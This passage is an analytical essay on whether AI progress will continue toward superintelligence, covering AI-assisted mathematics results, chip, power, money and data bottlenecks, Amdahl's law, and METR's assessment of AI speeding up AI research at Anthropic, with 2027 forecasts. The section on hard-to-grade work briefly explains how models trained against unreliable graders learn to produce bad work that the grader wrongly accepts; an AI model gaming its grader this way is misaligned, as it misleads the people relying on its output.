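Four days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI settled the exponent of matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers by the schoolbook method takes about n³ operations. The exponent is the lowest power of n that suffices when n is very large. It cannot be less than 2, because the answer alone has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. Between 1990 and 2024, researchers lowered the best known value from 2.3755 to 2.3713. In October 2026, OpenAI published a method that reaches 9/4, or 2.25. Shpilka (2026)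 soon gave an outside account of the method, with an explicit algorithm, in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4*. OpenAI's 111-page November paper proved that no method can do better. As Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, this contradicts the long-standing conjecture that the exponent is 2.

It also refutes the idea that a model trained on human writing can only return what experts already believe, since most experts believed something else on this question. The new method was more than a refinement of the old one. Computer scientists had shown in 2014 that a broad family of refinements to the standard approach could never get below 2.3078.

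Gary Marcus was impressed by the Riemann proof but not persuaded that it means much for AI in general. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he stresses that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months and that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge's account supports the point about guidance. The objection is much weaker against the matrix result, which belongs to a large collection of mathematics that OpenAI's systems generated.

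Both Marcus and Zador compare the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which relied on searching huge numbers of moves. Finding the proof surely took a great deal of search too. But a proof of only 100 steps, with ten plausible choices at each, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible paths, and no computer can try more than a tiny fraction of them. Any search must therefore pick out the promising paths, which mathematicians call insight when a person does it well. Another difference is that Deep Blue only played chess, whereas Claude does office work.

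The remaining objection is that the proof contains no new concepts, and Zador reports that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. But the second half of Tao's condition was about new connections. Zador sorted the steps of five formal proofs into 35 fields and found that the Riemann proof drew on the most fields (12) and had the highest share of links between fields (29 percent). His sorting was automatic and relied partly on file names, and a proof this long might draw on many fields anyway. So either Claude and Alpöge found a new connection or the problem did not need one. In both cases, predictions based on the supposed lack of new ideas were wrong, and anyone who still thinks it is a barrier has to name another task that it would prevent.

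Understanding might be one thing that is missing. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute is withholding its $1 million prize because its rules require mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). A fair next task for an AI would be to write a version that a number theorist can follow and use on other problems. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the proof enormously, perhaps at once, but it isn't clear whether people or machines will do it.

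### Judgment

The most serious candidate for a missing ingredient is judgment, the ability to choose well when no quick check will show whether the choice was good, as in deciding which problem deserves ten years of work or which of two advisers to believe. Success in mathematics is little evidence that AI has this ability, because mathematics is the field where checking is easiest.

Marcus comes closest to the view that present methods lack judgment. He points out that the Riemann proof depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people or more built over years. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing like either. In 2024, before the proof, he predicted that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes nearly the same distinction, writing that the methods should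 make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". That alarms him because he thinks building better AI can be tested too.

Kai Williams suggests that failure might look like a world in which models solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. METR's November results look a little like that. Models' time horizons on software tasks had grown again, but none of the AI evaluations they designed was useful to METR's staff. In the Riemann work, too, humans largely chose the route. The AI researcher Christian Szegedy said that Alpöge "made all the right (life) choices at the right time".

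A defender of the path can answer that judgment can be checked, though slowly. Drug trials end, companies fail, and forecasts come true or don't. People acquire judgment from such outcomes, and most see only a few dozen important ones in a career. A model that learned as much from each outcome as a person does could acquire judgment the same way, and could study far more cases. Present models need many more examples than people do, so a lack of judgment may be the data-efficiency problem in the fields where examples arrive most slowly. If so, progress on data efficiency should improve models' performance on tasks like METR's. If a model designed an evaluation unaided and METR's staff chose to adopt it, that would count against the claim that judgment is missing.

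## Which bottlenecks could stop or slow the trend

The argument's fifth premise is that developers will overcome the bottlenecks, which are of two kinds. Upstream bottlenecks limit how capable AI becomes. For example, if factories can't make enough chips, nobody can train the next, larger model. Downstream bottlenecks limit what a capable AI changes in the world. Even if an AI designed an excellent cancer drug in an afternoon, patients would still wait years for the clinical trials.

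That wait would not make the AI any less intelligent. Slow trials, cautious hospitals and reluctant regulators are therefore reasons to doubt the last of the three predictions that Dan Williams separated, that superintelligent systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. They don't show that superintelligence will not be built. Slow adoption could still eventually hold back the training of better models, because customers' payments help to buy the chips.

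### Chips

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, examined chips, electricity, money and data, and found no compelling reason for the growth in training compute to stop before 2030. The computing power used in the largest training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest run of 2030 would take about 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, a thousand times as many as the leading models of 2025. The biggest computing cluster of 2020 could perform about 10¹⁸ operations a second, so it would have needed more than 3,000 years to complete such a run.

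It has since become more doubtful. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, while the largest training runs grow fivefold. AI companies can outgrow the chip supply only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Suppose they have 20 percent and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples. After t years their share is

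20% × (4/3)ᵗ,

which is 41 percent after two and a half years and 84 percent after five. If the world's total grows only 2.5-fold a year, they reach 100 percent in about three and a half years, around the middle of 2029. After that they can grow only as fast as chip production does.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that production is slow to expand and that larger investments take longer.

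| Way to get more computing power | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

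Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year. On this estimate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing power in about 2035 instead of 2030. The slowdown has not yet appeared in the companies' budgets. The estimate started from growth of 2.2-fold a year at OpenAI, but Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that, as of November 2026, spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic.

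If spending stopped growing, the trend would slow but not end. Chips deliver about 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, so a fixed budget would buy ten times as much computing power after about six years. Training compute has recently grown tenfold in less than a year and a half. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, forecasts that this growth will be three to four times slower after 2027 to 2029. If time horizons depended on computing power alone, a fourfold slowdown would lengthen their doubling time from 3.6 months to a little over 14 months.

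Developers also need chips to run models after training them. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. The shortfall affects agents most because they work with long contexts. The newest Nvidia chips in the study could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000. In the year to November, capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so more efficient chips were making up part of the shortfall. This limit matters most for a superintelligence that consists of millions of copies.

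### Electricity

The world's AI data centers could draw about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, roughly as much as New York State at its peak. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, projects that US AI data centers alone could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if growth continues. All of American industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* describes electricity as the most acute constraint on US computing capacity.

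Connecting power plants and data centers to the grid is a bigger difficulty than generating the power. Before a new one can connect, the grid operator has to simulate its effect on power flows, and the utility may have to build upgrades. Operators process requests in order of arrival, and many requests are speculative. Developers have withdrawn 72 percent of requests made since 2000, and each withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies of projects later in the queue. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) reports that the median wait to connect a power plant rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

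Waits for grid connections already delay individual data centers, but companies can avoid them by generating their own power. When xAI opened its data center in Memphis in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so it installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. Such power usually costs more, but chips are so expensive that a company able to afford them can probably afford the electricity too. Data centers could also use less power when demand peaks. Ostrovsky notes that if they cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent at those times, the equivalent of switching off for 22 hours a year, the American grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts of demand. Engineers still have to work out how to interrupt large training runs safely.

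Supplying power to a single training run is harder. By 2030 the largest could need 10 gigawatts, and the biggest American power plant has a capacity of about 7. Developers could spread the run over linked sites, and Epoch AI has sketched a run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometers. But in its 2030 projections, Epoch AI acknowledges that runs beyond a few gigawatts may prove too hard to organize by then.

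### Money

Money can buy chips and power, so the most important limit may be how much investors will risk. Spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports the group's June 2026 projection that investment by five large builders (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to cover the difference with savings or outside money.

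So far, lenders have supplied the money for AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building program that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, a separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, a supplier, has promised to cover part of the loss if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on the largest portion with this guarantee and demanded 8.5 percent on the portion without it, which also ranks last for repayment. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. However, Broadcom profits from the same boom, so a collapse in demand for AI would hurt it along with the borrower, which makes the guarantee less reassuring.

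Growth in AI computing power should become harder to fund after 2027. To quadruple its computing power every year while chips deliver 49 percent more computing power per dollar each year, the industry would have to raise its spending about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, that means $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy by then.

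Slow adoption could hold back capability if it left developers with too few paying customers, but they don't need every institution to adopt AI. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. Over the same period, demand for coding and other agent work surged, while hospitals and courts changed little.

### Human-written text and training environments

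Developers can't quickly enlarge the stock of human writing by spending more money. Epoch AI's 2030 projections put the stock of public text at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens, and the datasets for leading models had been growing 2.7-fold a year. Meta used about 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens for Llama 3 in 2024. If a developer started with that amount and kept to the trend, its dataset would reach 10¹⁴ tokens in 2026 and 10¹⁵ in 2028.

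Pictures, video and sound might enlarge the stock of training data tenfold or more. But in the controlled comparisons described earlier, pictures added little to reasoning, so they could feed larger training runs without making a model much better at law or mathematics. Text that models write themselves looks more promising. Epoch AI cites an estimate that R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, generated trillions of tokens of practice during training from tens of millions of tokens of human-made, checkable material. OpenAI's pretraining loss also fell faster in 2026, when text should have been getting scarce.

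Practice of this kind requires a training environment, which consists of tasks, the software to do them in and a grader. One might contain a copy of an accounting program, a folder of messy invoices and a check on the final balance. Environments wear out. A model learns by comparing its better attempts with its worse ones, so it learns nothing from a task that it always passes or always fails. If it passes with probability p, the variance of its scores is

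p(1 − p),

which is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.01 when p is 99 percent. Developers therefore need a constant supply of harder tasks.

Developers make environments, so there is no fixed stock to run out. The limit is the cost of skilled people's time. Models can write many new tasks in programming and mathematics, where software can confirm that a solution works, but nobody knows how to write an equally dependable check for a merger negotiation.

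### Work that is hard to grade

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that score above its average. In a simple version, the push on each attempt is proportional to

r − r̄,

where r is the attempt's score and r̄ is the average score for that task. The model gets no other information about quality. A proof checker almost never accepts a false proof, so the reward goes to real successes. With a less reliable grader, much of the reward can go to failures.

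Suppose a grader passes 95 percent of good attempts and 5 percent of bad ones. If half the attempts are good, 95 percent of those it rewards are good. If only one attempt in 100 is good, the share falls to

0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495) ≈ 16 percent.

The model then learns mostly from bad work and increasingly produces the kinds that the grader wrongly accepts. Good attempts are rarest on the hardest tasks, so a grader that is adequate for training a model to do office work may be useless for training one to exceed experts.

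In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Similarly, in METR's November tasks, models designed AI evaluations that its staff did not find useful.

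This is good evidence of a gap, but showing that the gap is growing takes measurements from at least two dates. On the Remote Labor Index, where human judges, not an automatic check, grade the finished work, the best agents' score rose rapidly, from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months. But a freelancer's brief describes what the client wants, while a researcher has to decide what is worth finding out. Agents may be weaker at choosing a problem than at producing work that is hard to grade.

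Developers can also train a model to do the grading. People compare pairs of answers, and the grader learns a score for each answer such that

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ is the S-shaped function used in the capability index. The learned score then replaces the person for millions of attempts. Learned graders do help. A verifier that judged each step of a solution gave a large gain in mathematics, and criticism from a second agent improved the freelance projects.

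Automated judges were still far from dependable in mid-2026. The Center for AI Safety's judge passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as its human evaluators. Even if the judge passed everything the humans did, about two-thirds of its passes were wrong, and a model trained on its verdicts would get most of its reward for work that a client would refuse. Newer models may judge better. But people's preferences are not a dependable basis for training a grader when people can't assess either of the answers being compared, and an AI far above human experts would produce many such answers.

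### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl explained why speeding up most of a process may disappoint. If a fraction f of the original time becomes k times faster and the rest doesn't change,

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

Suppose AI makes 90 percent of a process 100 times faster and leaves the other 10 percent unchanged. The whole process then takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of the original time, so it is only about 9 times faster. Making the 90 percent ten times faster would speed up the whole process about 5.3 times, and making it infinitely fast would speed up the whole process only 10 times.

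In drug development, a larger share of the time stays unchanged. If a drug takes four years to design and eight to test, and AI makes only the design work 100 times faster, the total falls from 12 years to just over eight, a speedup of about 1.5 times. Epoch AI similarly projects that, under current rules, the drugs regulators approve by 2030 will be ones already in development.

The law treats the slow part as fixed, but in practice people can often change it. If new methods cut the testing in this example to three years, the whole process would be four times faster than at the start. Kapoor and colleagues ask what prevents computer simulations from replacing some tests and how regulators could reorganize their work. Queues and permits are the easiest delays to avoid. xAI finished its first Memphis data center in 122 days, while similar ones usually take one to two years to build.

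Other delays are physical. To learn whether a drug prevents relapse for five years, researchers have to wait five years, unless they find an early sign that reliably predicts the result. AI could still help by designing better candidates. If one candidate in ten passes its trials now and better design raised that to one in two, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs. Amdahl's law limits only the time per drug, which would stay the same.

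### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that bottlenecks after the invention of AI methods will keep change slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they regard as both transformative and normal. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and adopting them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the large economic effects to take decades, even if the methods improve quickly.

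That forecast could be right and superintelligence could still arrive soon, because adoption comes after capability. The essay also makes two claims about capability itself, that superintelligence is "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and that a fast takeoff should be rejected. The first claim is hard to sustain against a definition like the one in Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, which sets the minimum at the level of tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. That definition is clear enough, though it may be nearly impossible to test whether a system meets it.

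Narayanan and Kapoor had conceded more about AI's potential by November 2026, when they and Rishi Bommasani announced STABL, a research organization. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it. In 2025 they had seen no need to consider anything beyond a world in which people control advanced AI. The change is partly one of emphasis, since their earlier essay already allowed for AI far more capable than the systems of the time. They still believe that the speed of human and organizational change will limit the transformation of society more than AI's capabilities will.

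Kapoor and colleagues now place themselves between two camps. One expects superintelligence to remove the downstream bottlenecks, and they put many AI company leaders in it, including those who predict a century of progress within a few years. The other treats today's professions and rules as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues think both camps neglect the work of redesigning institutions. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, as an example of the harm done by the second attitude.

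People who expect the bottlenecks to disappear can argue that planning a trial, drafting a regulation and running a company are all cognitive tasks, so an AI that outperformed large organizations of experts would be better at those too. Instead of reforming a slow company, it might be able to run a new one. Epoch AI suggests that billions of AI workers able to do any remote job could presumably build organizations like today's technology companies. It also expects rapid progress in digital research to create strong incentives, and more resources, to speed up the physical part.

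This reply works better where the obstacle is bad organization than where it is consent, since a legislature can reject an excellent plan, or time, since some results take five years to appear. It also assumes that a superintelligence already exists, so it can't support the claim that one will be built. To build one, developers would have to find the chips, money and reliable graders with the help of weaker AI.

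## Whether AI research by AI can carry the trend further

Today's AI already helps build its successors. If each new model speeds up the research behind the next one, progress could exceed a straight-line projection, and AI might also find whatever present methods lack. The company leaders rely heavily on this feedback, but until 2026 outsiders had very few measurements of it.

### From Good's machine to the research intern

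In 1965 I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He assumed that each machine would improve on the last by enough to keep the process going. But the next improvement might be twice as hard to find while the new machine is only slightly better at finding it, in which case progress would slow.

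Good's account begins with a machine that already surpasses every human, but the current process began with much less capable machines and still involves people. A researcher has an idea for improving training. An agent writes the code, launches some small trial runs and monitors them for faults. The researcher decides what worked, and the company uses it to train a new model, without any model rewriting its own parameters. Some months later, the new model becomes the agent in people's tools.

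In *Research acceleration*, a post of September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people at OpenAI set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers about where automating AI research could lead. They write that many in the field expect AI to change the world more than any earlier technology did, because they expect it to automate AI research.

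An intelligence explosion requires recursive progress, in which the speed-up itself keeps growing. Research can get faster without this. For example, a better programming language might make every researcher twice as fast, and progress would then continue at twice the old rate.

### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Whether it keeps growing depends on a race between two effects. Better AI does more research per month, but the remaining improvements are harder to find. Forecasters summarize the race in one number, r. Let software efficiency be the amount of ability that developers get from a given amount of computation. Then

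r = doublings of software efficiency ÷ doublings of cumulative research effort.

Cumulative effort is all the research anyone has done so far. To double efficiency, researchers must multiply that total by 2^(1/r), so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Now suppose that AI does all the research and nothing else limits it. Once efficiency has doubled, the same chips can do twice as much research per month. Each doubling therefore takes

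2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The table starts from a first doubling of 6 months.

| r | First three doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9 | 27 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8 | 3 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, and a modest difference in r determines whether that takes three years or most of a career. But the first three doublings take 25 months when r is 0.7 and 16 months when it is 1.2, so an explosion would at first look much like a process that was going to slow down. When r is 1.2, the formula also implies infinitely many doublings within 55 months, which is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point as the easy improvements ran out.

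Estimating r requires knowing how fast efficiency and cumulative effort have grown, and both histories are uncertain. If efficiency had doubled every eight months while cumulative effort doubled every ten months, r would be 1.25. If effort had instead doubled every six months, r would be 0.75.

The assumption that nothing else limits research is also doubtful. Researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labor L and experiment compute K matter equally:

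research speed ∝ L^½ × K^½.

With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the labor raises research speed by a factor of only √2, or 1.41. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − ½) times as long as the last, so the doublings get shorter only if r exceeds 2. If r were 1.2 and the first doubling took 6 months, the next two would take 7.6 and 9.5 months. Proponents of an intelligence explosion can answer that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. If the compute needed for each experiment fell as fast as the compute needed for AI labor, the threshold would return to 1. That seems plausible for small trials, but some ideas need a test close to the size of the best current models, and those models keep growing.

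### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. From August 12 to October 29, METR kept the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at the company, who held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

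The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

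The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those alternatives fit the data about equally well. Drawing on other evidence too, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times.

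Unreleased models made a lasting change in the rate of progress look more likely. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that there had been one jump, at Claude Mythos, and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. That is harder to argue once the internal models are included. METR could date each internal model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, but it did not try the models itself.

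Faster progress does not show that AI caused the acceleration. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now try far more. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

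METR found that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this might come soon (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

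Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The 1.9 figure is a published measurement with known weaknesses, but readers must largely trust METR's judgment on the 80 percent figure and the absence of bottlenecks.

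In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of that report put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

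### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in three steps.

Progress comes partly from better software and partly from more training compute. If software contributes s and compute contributes c, the normal pace is s + c. To double the pace while c stays the same, software has to contribute 2s + c. If the two contributed equally before, software must improve three times as fast. If software supplied two-thirds of the progress, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Since AI may not be responsible for the whole acceleration, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

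Labor is only one input to better software. In her model, research speed rises with the square root of labor, so making software progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times the labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to hold the new pace. She guesses that after several months of this, the necessary speed-up is about tenfold.

Cotra means that the researcher has to think, read, type and do everything else ten times as fast. This is different from having the output of a team of ten, since ten people on one problem get in each other's way. She notes that this fits informal Slack polls among Anthropic's staff, who reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October.

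The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it may seem. METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already found in May that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. In an experiment that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. That result shows how badly people can misjudge their own speed, though it is weak evidence of how much today's far better agents help.

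### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project published its response five days after METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR is right, AI alone has raised the pace of progress 1.7-fold. This surprised them. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose model-based forecast was the most aggressive of theirs, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4 percent.

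They then used several methods to estimate when AI would reach the level of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers working without it.

| Method | Projected arrival of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own speed-up exponentially | Mid-2028 |
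| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run. The last method simulates many futures, each with different assumptions about things like how quickly ideas get harder to find. Lifland and colleagues kept only the futures with a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026 and looked at when SAR arrived in them. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later, because growth in the remaining futures was slower than usual.

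After weighing these results, all the forecasters expected SAR in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which would outdo top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had previously given SAR a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

Most of the dates fall within a year of one another, but the methods are not independent. Several use Anthropic's own figures, and one depends on the polls. The filtered simulations have a further problem. If hardly any of a model's futures match what happened, the model probably left something out, and the few that match may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion. They rushed to publish the post because they thought the matter was urgent,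 and warned that it might contain errors.

METR's findings show one increase in the rate of progress. They don't show that r is above 1 either, because one increase doesn't show whether another will follow.

### Tadepalli's objections

Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but two weeks later he was no longer comfortable with it. He accepts that Anthropic has sped up but disputes what caused the speedup and how far it extends.

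Tadepalli notes that METR ruled out training compute as the explanation but not experiment compute, the chips that researchers use to try things out. He estimates that if Anthropic's experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would have sped up by a factor of 1.24, even if AI helped no more than before. If AI contributed another factor of 1.5, the combined speedup would be about 1.9, without researchers having to become anywhere near ten times faster. Tadepalli thinks such growth in experiment compute is very likely, since a company whose researchers have suddenly become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips.

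That last point partly weakens his argument. If Anthropic bought extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI still contributed to the result. But the distinction matters a lot for a forecast, because a company can't keep increasing its researchers' share of its chips indefinitely. Once that share stops growing, compute for experiments can grow only as fast as the company's total supply.

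Tadepalli's criticism of the 12-fold polls is more damaging. He applies a model from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, in which Ryan Greenblatt had asked exactly what question staff were given in an earlier Anthropic survey and how long they spent answering. In Tadepalli's first calculation, a sevenfold speed-up of researchers was enough to explain overall progress 1.6 times as fast. He then calculated that a sevenfold speed-up would also mean Anthropic would rather dismiss 98 percent of its researchers, or lose 91 percent of its experiment compute, than go without frontier AI.

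The figure for dismissals can be checked if research speed rises with the square root of headcount, as his numbers seem to imply. Dismissing 98 percent leaves one researcher in 50, which would slow research by a factor of about 7, the square root of 50. He suspects that few people at Anthropic would accept the trade.

Tadepalli reports that in an OpenAI survey of its own researchers, the median respondent was willing to give up 40 percent of the team's headcount, or 30 percent of its compute, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Keeping 60 percent of the staff corresponds to a speed-up of 1/√0.6, or about 1.3. In the same model, that speed-up makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

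The comparison is slightly unfair to Anthropic because OpenAI's researchers work at a different company and were comparing new AI with somewhat older AI, which leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already did for them. But METR's baseline was also a period when researchers had some help from AI, so leaving out the older help distorts the comparison less than it first appears. People are also probably no better at imagining the loss of 40 percent of their colleagues than at estimating their own speed. Tadepalli thinks the true effect is above 1.12, though not far above it. The two questions are about much the same benefit, but the answers were 12 and 1.3, so neither answer is a sound basis for a date.

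His remaining objection would stand even if METR were right about everything. METR's assessment covers how fast AI is taking over AI research, and it contains no evidence about whether an AI that is superb at AI research would soon be superb at law, medicine and management too. In the AI Futures Model, the step from SAR to TED-AI is just another milestone of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take decades usually deny this, because they think progress in other fields needs data that can only come from those fields. METR's assessment gives someone who held that view before November no reason to abandon it. The forecast of SAR in 2027 therefore has much better support than the forecast of TED-AI before 2028.

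### The view from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other leading developers report smaller effects. The activity of OpenAI's agents has grown greatly, and they produce more than three days of research output for each day of work by the company's human researchers (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), measures where the agents still fall short. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. The Rundown AI reports that a person had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, and the success charts leave out uncertain results.

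OpenAI's figures also show that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But the figures show that they had more chips too, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents. Tadepalli sees the same problem at Anthropic.

The measured speed-up tends to be smaller when the measure is closer to the quality of the finished model. In a document on its own use of AI, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. Staff felt 12 times faster, while the models improved about twice as fast. Amdahl's law predicts this gap if agents speed up the typing but leave much of the waiting and deciding unchanged. OpenAI also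 expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity.

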